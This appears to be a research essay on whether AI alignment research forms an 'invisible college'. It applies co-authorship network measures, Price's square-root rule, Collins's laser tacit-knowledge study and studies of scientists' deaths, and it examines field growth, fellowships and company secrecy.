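The table gives their estimates for nine fields. The third column shows the calculated effect of doubling, and the last shows the number of authors when the giant component formed.

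| Field | α | Rise in links per author when authors double | Authors when the giant component formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 30% | 114 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 28% | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 28% | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 21% | 6,285 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 16% | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 16% | 228 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 13% | 157 |
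| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 9% | 61 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 4% | 18 |

The exception was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, which most physicists rejected. Its α was consistent with 1. *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008) counts 871 papers and 1,637 authors in that field, almost as many people as in the 200 alignment papers. The cold fusion authors never formed a giant component, whereas cosmological inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had one by the time it had 114 authors.

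Bettencourt and Kaiser think shared concepts and techniques cause the change, because people can work with strangers once they agree on the problems and how to attack them. *Scale-free identity* (2024) goes further and describes the result as a collaboration network "coordinated by an invisible college". But counting links can't show that anybody coordinated them. Two hundred laboratory heads who each write papers with a few neighbours could produce the same α as a circle of leaders who set priorities for everyone.

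In an earlier journal paper, *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur suggest that "pathological" fields never form a giant component. Their only example is cold fusion, which is little evidence for such a broad claim. Citron and Way tested the idea on 50 topics in condensed matter physics, identified by computer from the wording of 189,000 papers. In 22 topics, scattered teams joined into a loose chain and then into a dense component. Another 17 stopped at the loose chain, and nine showed little or no sign of a giant component.

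The lack of a giant component in half of condensed matter physics is not usually taken as a sign that something is wrong with the field. Citron and Way say that teams in some fields seldom need to work together, and that the archive missed many experimental papers. When they used a second database with better coverage, ten experimental topics formed large components. If a set of alignment papers has no giant component, the reason may simply be that too many papers are missing from the set.

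### When bigger teams look like closer ties

Applied to alignment, α has a more basic problem, which is that it also rises when papers get longer author lists. Suppose that 1,200 people write one paper each in teams of five. Each person has four co-authors, so there are 2,400 links. Another 1,200 people then enter the field and write one paper each in teams of six, which adds 3,000 links. The number of authors has doubled and the number of links has gone from 2,400 to 5,400. This gives

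α = log₂(5,400 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 1.17,

the same as for carbon nanotubes. Yet no two teams in this imaginary field have a member in common.

Bettencourt and Kaiser also found that the giant component formed once the average author had between about 1.7 and 4 links, depending on the field. A single nine-author alignment paper gives each of its authors eight links, so alignment would pass this threshold even if its teams had no members in common.

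The 200-paper study can't be used to calculate α, because α is a slope and requires totals from several dates. The study gives only one total for eleven years. Nobody seems to have published a value of α for alignment.

### The square-root rule

Another shortcut is meant to give the size of the core directly. Price proposed that half the papers in a field come from a number of authors equal to the square root of the total number of authors. The 200 alignment papers have 1,815 authors, which gives a core of about 43 people. Roytburg and Miller's conference sample has 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, which gives a core of about 98.

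Neither number is evidence that alignment has a core, although both look plausible and 98 is close to Price's limit of about a hundred for an invisible college. The rule assumes that a core exists and calculates its size only from the number of names on the list, so a list of 9,634 people in any field would also give 98.

The size of the core also depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Roytburg and Miller's full sample of 20,690 safety and ethics authors gives a core of 144, while the 1,233 safety-only authors with two or more papers give a core of 35. *Price's law is not intensive* (2021), a blog post, points out that the rule is unstable when a field expands in this way. For example, two separate fields of 1,600 authors each have cores of 40, for a total of 80 people. Treated as one field of 3,200 authors, they have a core of 57, so 23 people drop out of the core although nobody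 has done anything differently.

The safety-only list of 9,634 authors is an especially poor place to look for a core, because it excludes many of the productive authors most likely to belong to one. Each extra paper gives an author another chance to match an ethics keyword and be classed as mixed. Only 9% of authors with one paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more.

*A Review of Theory and Practice in Scientometrics* (2015) notes that Price's rule follows from Alfred Lotka's 1926 finding that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². If A people have written exactly one paper, then A/n² people have written n papers each, which makes A/n papers between them. Summing over n, up to a most productive author with about A papers, gives a total of roughly A ln A papers. Authors with more than √A papers wrote half of these, because ln √A is half of ln A, and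 there are about √A such authors. Since A is about 61% of all authors, √A is not far from the square root of the total number of authors.

For 1,815 authors, A would be about 1,100. The derivation therefore holds only if one author wrote about that many papers, but the collection contains only 200.

Real fields also tend to have fewer very prolific authors than Lotka's law implies. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) found that in artificial intelligence research, the number of authors with n papers falls as 1/n^2.84, and about 81% of authors wrote only one paper. Newman's exponents were 2.86 for biomedicine and 3.41 for computer science. If alignment followed the curve for artificial intelligence, the top 43 of 1,815 authors would account for roughly a sixth of the output instead of half, counting a joint paper once for each author.

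Glänzel and Schubert (1985), in *Price distribution*, worked out an exact distribution of papers among authors that would satisfy the rule, but found no empirical support for the distribution as a model of how much scientists publish.

Authorship counts are more informative. Kirchner and colleagues found that a few people wrote a much larger share of the work on alignment foundations than of the work on tool alignment. The square-root rule would predict cores of the same size in both subfields if they had the same number of authors.

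### A test that could find a core

To find out whether alignment has a core, researchers would need a much more inclusive collection than the 200 papers, with a date on every item. They could start with the arXiv safety papers assembled for *A genealogy of AI safety*, which counts each paper only once, and add conference papers and forum posts. They would have to set the rule for including papers before looking at who wrote them, because that rule can greatly change the number of authors counted. Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2008 data on carbon nanotubes had 25,464 authors up to 2005, but their 2015 data had only 4,190 up to 2011.

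They would then need to estimate α for each year. One year gives only one point on the curve, so in practice they would take the slope over, say, the previous five years and see whether it was rising. *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations* shows how the first few years of data can mislead. Its data began in 1991, and the giant component appeared to grow quickly after that, but only because earlier links were missing. Alignment data that began in 2020 could show the same false growth.

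To control for larger teams, researchers could randomly shuffle author names across papers while keeping the number of authors on each paper and the number of papers each person wrote in a year. If α in the real network was no higher than in the shuffled ones, longer author lists and busier authors would be enough to explain it.

Old links are another complication, because two people who wrote together in 2015 and then lost touch still count as connected in 2025. Citron and Way let links expire after two, five or ten years. Some topics barely changed with limits of five or ten years, but in one the giant component began to break up when links lasted five years or less. Alignment researchers change jobs often and their topics have shifted a great deal, so the giant component in their field might also begin to break up if old links expired.

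A forum post usually has one author, so adding posts to a co-authorship network increases N without adding links, which lowers α. The theorists who looked most like an invisible college in 2022 would then seem isolated. A second network for the forum would make more sense, linking two people whenever they had commented on each other's posts.

None of this would show who exchanges unfinished work, so identifying the core would take a survey like Crane's. Researchers could ask everyone in the collection, including people with one paper or only forum posts, whom they had exchanged unfinished work with in the past three months. Respondents should be free to name anyone. The core would be the people whom many others named and who named each other, however much they had published.

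Getting enough replies would be hard. Busy, well-connected people may be the least likely to fill in a form, and most members of the NIH's groups never returned a usable one.

Researchers could then compare the survey's core with a list of the most productive authors. Two lists of 43 names drawn at random from 1,815 people would have about one name in common. An overlap of 30 names would suggest that publication counts are a decent substitute for a survey. If the overlap was small but the people in the survey's core still named each other across several institutions, alignment would have a core that the co-authorship studies had missed. If the answers were scattered over hundreds of people, few of whom named each other, alignment would be a connected specialty without an invisible college, even with 95% of its authors in one component.

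## Do ideas travel through personal contact?

A complete list of who exchanges drafts with whom would not show whether the exchanges matter, because two researchers can talk every week and still learn everything important from public papers. Price and Crane's model holds only if personal contact conveys something that reading doesn't, or at least conveys it sooner. Members of the NIH's mailing lists said that memos had given them early leads, but memos are documents too. The classic evidence that documents are sometimes not enough comes from a study of lasers.

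### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at ordinary air pressure. Nobody else had run a gas laser above about half that pressure, because the electric discharge that powers it tends to collapse into an arc. The laboratory had built its laser in 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000.

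Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, he asked each laboratory who else was working on the laser, and found seven in Britain that had built one or were trying to. This method can miss people nobody knows, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, looked through grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on his list. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

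Collins could tell whether people had learned to build a laser by whether theirs worked. This gave him an advantage over Crane, who could only ask people what had influenced them.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles, although several had tried. Laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In Price's account, members of a college both circulate drafts and visit each other, but visits helped laboratories build this laser more than drafts did.

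One electrode design needed a curved shape. The laboratory that supplied the design described the curve with a set of equations, which gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets worked perfectly well. Collins estimated that a conversation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

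The Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an even simpler example. Someone building a laser from a circuit diagram naturally puts the heavy capacitor on the bench, which makes the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who has seen a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Collins used the term tacit knowledge for know-how that people cannot fully put into words and that others learn by working with them. The capacitor's position is easy to describe, but often nobody had noticed that it mattered, because even the people with working lasers didn't fully understand them. One of the Canadians said he had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

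Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. This would be hard to allow for in a co-authorship study, where a broker may link two groups on the map but be unable to pass a skill between them.

Collins mapped twelve links through which the skill had passed between laboratories. Four involved long stays by visiting fellows, students on placement or temporary staff. Six followed earlier exchanges about other equipment or problems, and most of the rest depended on some acquaintance. In one case, someone at the laboratory seeking help had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. Only one link began with a letter to strangers, and it seemed fragile until student placements strengthened it.

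### Rivals who kept quiet

Most of the British laboratories learned from a government defence laboratory that Collins called Grimbledon, but they hardly helped each other. Of the 15 possible pairs among the other six laboratories, eight did not know of each other's interest in the laser. But ignorance wasn't the main obstacle, because even after people learned from Collins's interviews who else was working on it, nobody got in touch. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, again without result.

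The universities saw each other as rivals. One had lost a grant because its project was too similar to another university's, and several smaller laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and get ahead. Nobody refused a visit outright, but scientists showed visitors only part of the apparatus, or answered questions without volunteering anything. One scientist said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Grimbledon could be generous because it was too far ahead to worry about competition from universities.

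This rivalry makes the main result harder to interpret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gave enough detail to prove you had done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some of the knowledge missing from the articles was therefore secret rather than tacit, and the scientists might have included it if they had been more honest.

A fairer test was just beginning as Collins wrote. An American laboratory had set out to follow a new article that gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the machining tool. Its staff began by phoning the people who wrote it to check the measurements. After the call they decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

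Collins later found a much longer delay, which he describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). Russian scientists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how little energy a crystal loses as it vibrates. No one in the West repeated the measurements until the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins blames at least part of the delay on a failure to pass on tacit knowledge. Western physicists may also have been slow to believe the Russian figures.

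### What people can't report on a form

Collins used the laser study to criticise the surveys that Crane and others had relied on. These surveys treat knowledge as separate items that one person hands to another. In his example, a former pupil can say which week a teacher explained how to solve equations, but can't say when anyone taught them to use symbols, or that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in print. Researchers who fill in a survey will likewise name people who told them something memorable, and leave out those from whom they gradually picked up a way of working.

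People also forget who gave them an idea. Collins quotes a theoretical physicist who said that many colleagues no longer know after six months. Crane had argued that a questionnaire at least captures the most important influences. Collins doubted this because the sociologist Mark Granovetter had argued that ideas often reach a group through weak ties. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same things, so a new idea is more likely to come from a distant acquaintance, whom people can easily leave off a questionnaire.

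These are good reasons not to rely on a survey alone, but Collins also identified links from what people told him in interviews. His evidence is stronger than Crane's mainly because he could check it against a working machine. He also admitted that the laser suited his argument unusually well, because the field was so new that nobody had learned the skills as a student, and much of the know-how was visible in the apparatus.

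It is harder to tell whether theorists learn through personal contact. In earlier surveys, they said they learned mostly from publications, and Collins replied that people may not notice where their knowledge comes from. He may be right, but that reply could explain away almost any survey result. It is therefore easier to judge whether contact matters to alignment theorists by looking at what they do after a contact begins or ends than by asking what they remember about it.

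### When a leading scientist dies

Well-connected scientists may publish more because their contacts help them, or they may have good contacts because they already publish a lot. Sudden deaths help researchers separate these explanations, because they end contacts for reasons unrelated to anyone's research.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied what happened after 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors at US medical schools and matched 96% of them with someone who had a similar career and publication record but whose own eminent collaborator had not died. They compared the two groups' output, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

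In simplified form, their model is

expected output = exp(β × D + other terms),

where D is 0 before the death and 1 from the following year. The other terms allow for career stage, the calendar year and lasting differences between people. The estimate of β was −0.086, and since exp(−0.086) is about 0.918, output fell by 8.2%. After removing papers written with the dead scientist, which obviously had to stop, the fall was still 5.3%. It took three or four years to show clearly, and output did not recover.

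In Azoulay and colleagues' regressions, the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's lost about 17% of their output, compared with 6.5% for the others. Co-authors at the same institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Co-authors of scientists with good connections to NIH funding panels also lost no more than other co-authors, so losing access to money doesn't seem to explain the fall.

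The economists concluded that an "invisible college" of people with shared interests had lost a source of ideas. This fits Price's picture of a group spread over many institutions, but the economists did not observe conversations. On average, co-authors had published their last paper with the scientist more than nine years before the death. Some were probably no longer in touch with the scientist and may have been affected, like any other reader, by the loss of the papers the scientist would have published.

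Some co-authors had only appeared with the scientist in the middle of a long author list, where people in the life sciences have often had little to do with each other. These co-authors could read the scientist's papers like everyone else, and they suffered no overall loss. But they were under 8% of the sample, and the difference between them and the other co-authors was only marginally significant.

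### What outsiders did afterwards

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened in a research area after an eminent scientist died, including to people who had never worked with the scientist. They looked at 452 life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after a long illness.

The economists wanted to define research areas without relying on who cited or knew whom, so they used the "related articles" feature of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The feature finds papers with similar words and subject headings. For example, PubMed listed 72 articles related to a 1998 paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz. Each such list counted as one small subfield. The 452 scientists had 3,076 subfields, which the economists compared with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who were still alive.

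After a scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% in the affected subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, and the rise among non-collaborators kept growing until, within five years, it had made up for the loss. The 20.7% differs so much from the 8.2% in the earlier study because it covers only the dead scientist's own subfields, and some collaborators presumably kept publishing on other topics.

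Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on its central questions, but they cited more recent research from elsewhere and mostly did not build on the dead scientist's work. Their papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so some of these papers replaced work they would have done in other areas.

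The contrast between collaborators and everyone else is the best evidence here that ideas travel through personal contact. If a subfield had lost only a supply of good papers, people who never met the scientist should have suffered too. This evidence isn't conclusive, because newcomers from other areas had never depended on those papers.

The study also gives critics of closed groups some support. Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the eminent scientist was alive, even though only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on an NIH funding panel and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a prominent person was enough to deter outsiders. After the scientist's death, fewer outsiders entered fields where the remaining researchers often wrote papers together, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

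The economists warn that their results may not apply where research needs expensive equipment or takes place in companies, and both are now true of much alignment research.

### Fellowships as apprenticeships

Fellowships are the nearest thing in alignment to the long visits that Collins described. Fellows at the training programme MATS work with a mentor for twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. The mentor may work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or a nonprofit. More than 80% of fellows who apply to stay another 6 to 12 months succeed. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months.

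In August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni and said that 75% of those who finished before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. That is roughly 335 people, since MATS had trained 446 fellows by about the start of that year. The figure covers more than alignment research, because fellows can also study subjects such as policy and biosecurity. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* names Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus among the alumni.

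An earlier MATS survey, from 2024, gives a similar overall figure. It received replies from 72 alumni, or 46% of those who had attended the first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a PhD project. Alumni whose careers had gone well may have been more likely to reply.

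Companies also run their own fellowships. More than 35% of past fellows in Anthropic's programme went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company.

As a result, people who once shared an office now work for competing companies, nonprofits and government bodies. By 2025, more than 200 MATS alumni were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR. Friendships from a cohort could link these employers, much as an old colleague or a best man linked the laser laboratories. But employment figures can't show whether former fellows still talk to each other about their research.

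Fellows' own accounts of what they gained are a little more informative. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni with 123 respondents, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the survey's written summary, people mentioned connections more often than skills, but its own table shows the opposite. Collins would expect an apprentice to acquire skills, whereas a stronger résumé or a good reference can help someone get a job without passing on any ideas.

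### One method and the people who carried it

Contrastive activation addition is a way to steer a language model without retraining it. Researchers write pairs of examples that differ in one trait, such as one answer that flatters the user and one that doesn't. They record the numbers inside the model, called activations, for each example. If a⁺ is the activation for the flattering answer in a pair and a⁻ the activation for the other, then averaging over n pairs gives a steering vector:

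v = (1/n) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻).

Adding a multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes increases how much it flatters the user, and subtracting a multiple of v reduces the flattery.

Nina Panickssery worked on the method as a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023, mentored by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The paper came out that December and won an award in 2024 at ACL, a major conference on language processing. Panickssery joined Anthropic, and within about three years of her own fellowship she was mentoring new researchers at MATS and at SPAR, another training programme.

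This looks a lot like the skill transfers in Collins's study, since each step involved people working together for months. But it doesn't show that people had to work together to learn the method. The paper is public, and a competent programmer could probably apply the method without meeting anyone who had used it. Anthropic could also have learned about the method from Hubinger before Panickssery arrived.

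Two teams that share an idea may have found it independently, and several groups published related ways of steering models in 2022 and 2023. Even the TEA laser was almost invented independently elsewhere, since Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

Tracing one method can show a route that an idea might have taken. To find out whether personal contact mattered, researchers would have to compare people who had it with similar people who didn't.

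### Do thanked readers use an idea first?

Forum posts on alignment often thank the people who commented on a draft. Researchers could collect several hundred posts that introduce a method or a distinctive argument, and record when each thanked person first used it in their own work. They would then compare these people with other forum users who wrote on the same subjects, published about as often and commented on the finished post. Merely linking to the post shouldn't count as using the idea.

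However, authors choose who reads their drafts, and they are likely to send them to people already interested in the subject, who might have taken up the idea anyway. A better comparison would follow the same person across several posts by the same author, some that thank that person and some that don't. This would control for lasting differences between people, but the author might still have chosen that person for a particular draft because of what that person was working on at the time.

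The size of the head start also matters. Suppose a draft circulates for six weeks before publication. If the readers thanked in the post use its idea about six weeks sooner than others, but the two groups no longer differ a year later, the draft gave the thanked readers early access but probably no lasting advantage. That would fit Price's claim that insiders hear things first. If the thanked readers are still more likely to be using the idea a year later, or use it more successfully, their exchange with the author may have taught them something that the post did not.

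If thanked readers were no quicker than the others, that would count against the model, at least for ideas that people can explain in a post. Collins's argument would be unaffected, because commenting on a document is a poor way to learn a practical skill.

### Does a method follow a researcher to a new job?

If alignment ideas build up in people, a team that hires an experienced researcher should adopt that person's methods sooner than a similar team that has only read the papers.

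Suppose that a method appears in 5% of a team's papers before the new colleague arrives and 25% two years later. Meanwhile, its use by similar teams that hired nobody with the relevant experience rises from 5% to 20%. The difference attributable to the move is then

(25 − 5) − (20 − 5) = 5 percentage points,

although a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested 20. The count should leave out papers that the new colleague co-wrote. Otherwise it would mostly show that people keep using their own methods.

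Wang and Barabási (2021) report in *The Invisible College* that a university department becomes more productive after it hires a star scientist, and that the quality of its later recruits also rises. But a department that can attract a star may already be improving. Similarly, an alignment team may hire an expert in a method because it has already decided to use that method.

Two events in 2024 help with part of this problem. When the Future of Humanity Institute closed and MIRI gave up technical research, some researchers had to look for new work for reasons that had little to do with their next employer's plans. Their new employers still chose them, so it would help to look at skills other than the ones they were hired for.

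Researchers could also separate the effect of contact from that of practical skill by comparing recruits who had used a method with recruits who had only discussed it with its users. Collins would expect only the first group to pass it on, since nobody in his study learned to build the laser from someone who had never built one. If both groups passed it on equally well, conversation would be enough to spread a method.

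The model would be less plausible if teams that hired a practitioner adopted the method no sooner than teams that hired none, or if the method appeared only in the newcomer's own papers. Published work shows only part of what happens inside companies, so a negative result would be easier to trust if it came from university and nonprofit teams.

### Do former colleagues change direction?

Departures such as those from Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026 allow a study closer to those of scientists' deaths. Researchers could record what each leaver's colleagues and co-authors worked on in the two years before the departure, and compare any later change with that of similar people whose colleagues and co-authors had all stayed. They could also check whether outsiders moved into the leaver's topics.

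Departures are much worse than deaths for isolating the effect of personal contact. Someone may leave because the company is already changing its research plans, in which case colleagues would have switched topics anyway. People who leave can also still message their old colleagues, read drafts and meet them for lunch.

That continued contact makes it possible to tell an invisible college from an ordinary workplace. In an invisible college, a researcher who moves from a company to a nonprofit should remain a source of ideas for former colleagues, so their research should change direction less than if the researcher had left alignment and stopped talking about it. If their research changed just as much in both cases, their ideas probably depended on sharing an employer. If it changed no more than the comparison group's even after someone left the field, that would be stronger evidence against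 the model.

A few departures are too few to answer this question. *Superstar Extinction* estimated β from 112 deaths, with a standard error of 0.025. With ten departures and data of otherwise similar quality, the standard error would be √(112/10) times as large, or about 0.084. Output would then have to fall by around 15%, nearly twice the fall that followed the death of an eminent scientist, before researchers could be reasonably sure that the change wasn't due to chance.

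The life scientists' output also took three or four years to fall noticeably. Alignment researchers publish faster, so any effect might appear sooner, but data from the first few months after autumn 2026 would be of very little use. A better study would pool departures from many organisations over several years and choose in advance which colleagues to follow.

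## Have growth and company secrecy changed how researchers share work?

Someone who leaves a company can keep sharing ideas with former colleagues only if they still have time for each other and their employers let them talk. Both were easier in 2015, when everyone working on alignment could have fitted into one lecture room and AI companies had few products to protect.

### Counting people and papers

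Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so people usually estimate their number by listing AI safety organisations and adding up their full-time staff. This gives about 50 technical researchers for 2015, but one person who was in the field then remembers at most 30. The higher figure comes from assuming that each organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. Estimates for later years are less uncertain. They give about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work in 2022, rising to about 600 and 500 by September 2025.

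Even 600 is probably too low, because it leaves out academics who work on alignment but don't belong to a safety organisation. The list also included only 10 technical researchers at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, while someone who works there put the number at about 18. The 2025 update raised most of the estimates for earlier years, apparently because it included people whom earlier counts had missed. If later updates raise the 2025 estimate in the same way, the true number was perhaps 900 to 1,200.

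*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. The papers came from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The study counted papers as safety research if they were mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A similar count covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, but runs from 2019 into 2026.

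| What the count includes | Early figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of AI safety organisations | 300 (2022) | 600 (September 2025) |
| Non-technical staff of such organisations | 100 (2022) | 500 (September 2025) |
| Preprints and forum posts on alignment, from Kirchner and colleagues | under 20 (2017) | over 400 (2022) |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 9 (2019) | 999 (2026, without NeurIPS) |
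| Safety papers at ten conferences, from Silva | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of technical staff at safety organisations doubled, while safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 48 to 744. If those staff had written all the papers, each would have had to publish, on average, nearly eight times as many in 2025 as in 2022.

It is more likely that most of the new authors work outside known safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers at these conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did, or 16%. The method misses about a tenth of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop in share. Some of the other papers may be work that people would have done anyway and once would have published under another name, such as research on making models resist attacks.

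### Which of Crane's stages?

Crane's four stages are a few pioneers, exponential growth, a slowdown, and decline. Judged by the number of papers, alignment is in the second stage. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, and 374 more in 2025 than in 2024. The 2026 total does not yet include NeurIPS, but it is already 255 higher than the 2025 total. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as in 2025 (5,286, by Silva's count) and 8.3% of them are about safety, as at the other two conferences, the 2026 total will be about 1,440, nearly twice the 2025 total.

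Safety research's share of all accepted papers, though, grew roughly linearly, by 2.7 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.2 in 2026. The number of safety papers is accelerating partly because the conferences are expanding. Crane took exponential growth as a sign of a college and linear growth as a sign that there was none, so the same papers could support either conclusion, depending on whether growth is measured by number or by share.

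The staff figures are also hard to interpret. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. One reader of the graph thought it was starting to bend into an S-curve in 2025, but the data stopped that September, so it excluded any organisation founded later in the year. For non-technical staff, a straight line fits the whole period from 2010 to 2025 fairly well, even though growth picked up around 2023. By Crane's rule, linear growth would mean that people in AI policy have no invisible college, but the middle of an S-curve also looks straight, so the growth could still be part of one.

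A narrower boundary, drawn around research on the theory of agents, would probably put the community in stage four instead. This research, which MIRI pursued until it gave up technical work, accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences. The low count is weak evidence of decline, though, because researchers in this area never relied much on conferences.

I think stage two best describes technical alignment research as a whole. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so most researchers seem to agree at least on how to measure progress, as Kuhn would expect of people doing normal science. But machine learning in general relies on such metrics, so alignment researchers may simply have inherited them.

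The growth fits stage two of Crane's model better than her explanation for it, that a college's leaders bring in the newcomers. Most of the recent papers come from people with no visible tie to the organisations that started the field. Perhaps they became interested by reading the field's earlier work, or ChatGPT attracted people who had never heard of MIRI. Either could produce exponential growth without an invisible college.

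### One college dissolved, or several?

The field outgrew Price's limit of about a hundred people sometime between 2015 and 2022. A researcher who can stay in regular contact with 100 others could keep up with everyone in a field of 30, about one colleague in six in a field of 600, and about one in a hundred of the 9,634 authors in Roytburg and Miller's data whose papers matched only safety keywords. So the field as a whole can no longer be an invisible college, although it may contain one or more.

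The early invisible college may have dissolved as the field grew. Alignment would then be an ordinary part of machine learning, in which people swap drafts within their own laboratories and learn about other work from preprints and conferences. Alternatively, the college may have split into separate ones for each research approach. People who study how models work internally would then still exchange drafts across companies and universities, but rarely with people who test models for dangerous abilities.

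The paper counts are weak evidence for a split. The three conferences have 657 papers on interpretability. They have nine on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it might be trying to cause harm, and another five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. People who work on these last two subjects must mostly share their results in other ways, as they would if the field had split into small groups with their own informal channels. But both subjects are young, and researchers may just not have submitted their work to conferences yet.

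Interpretability is too big to be one invisible college. Roytburg and Miller's data have 3.2 authors for every paper, and at that rate 657 papers would have about 2,100 authors. Training programmes such as MATS are also evidence against a clean split, since they put people with different approaches in the same office for months.

The original group may also still be there, but as a smaller part of the field. The number of papers linked to a safety organisation or funder rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, even as their share fell. People at these organisations could be in touch with each other as much as ever.

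A survey of who exchanges unfinished work with whom could distinguish these possibilities if it also recorded each person's employer and research approach. If most exchanges were between people at the same institution, the invisible college would have dissolved. If they crossed institutions but stayed within the same approach, it would have split by approach. Frequent exchanges across both would mean a single college had survived.

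People who work on popular approaches will often exchange drafts with each other just because there are so many of them, so the survey would need a baseline. Let s be the share of exchanges between institutions that stay within an approach, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be each approach's share of all the people taking part, counting a person once for every exchange. The excess over chance is then

s − (p₁² + p₂² + ...).

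If four approaches had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, 30% of exchanges would fall within an approach by chance. If the actual figure were 70%, the excess would be 0.4, and the case for several colleges would be fairly strong. An excess near zero would mean a researcher's approach made no difference to whom they exchanged drafts with.

Both readings are claims about change, which one survey can't show. Comments on the Alignment Forum date back to 2018, so researchers could calculate the same figure for each year. That would cover only the people who still use the forum, who may be the last to lose touch with each other.

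### What companies let out

Growth makes it harder for researchers to know everyone in the field, but company rules can stop even those who know each other from sharing work. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what staff could publish and post, as they turned research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there but suspected it would be harder to stay insulated now.

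An anonymous former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for anything that might look bad. The former employee said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour, and that people stopped taking on projects they didn't expect the company to clear. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

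These accounts come from one article and describe one company, and people who have left may be those the rules annoyed most. The accounts are still plausible, since any company that sells products has reasons to check what its staff say in public. If they are accurate, some projects never start, so other researchers also see a skewed sample of the company's work.

The reviewers read blog posts as well as papers, which matters for informal exchange because many alignment researchers use posts to try out unfinished ideas. Most people wouldn't send a half-formed idea to a legal team for approval, but they might still mention it to a friend over lunch.

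Secrecy could therefore make personal contact more valuable. Members of Price's colleges heard about results months before others did, but someone with a friend at an AI company might hear about results that are never published. Secrecy could also end the exchange if staff take confidentiality seriously. Zuccala, an information scientist who tried to define the invisible college, remarked that a secretive specialty such as cryptography may not form one.

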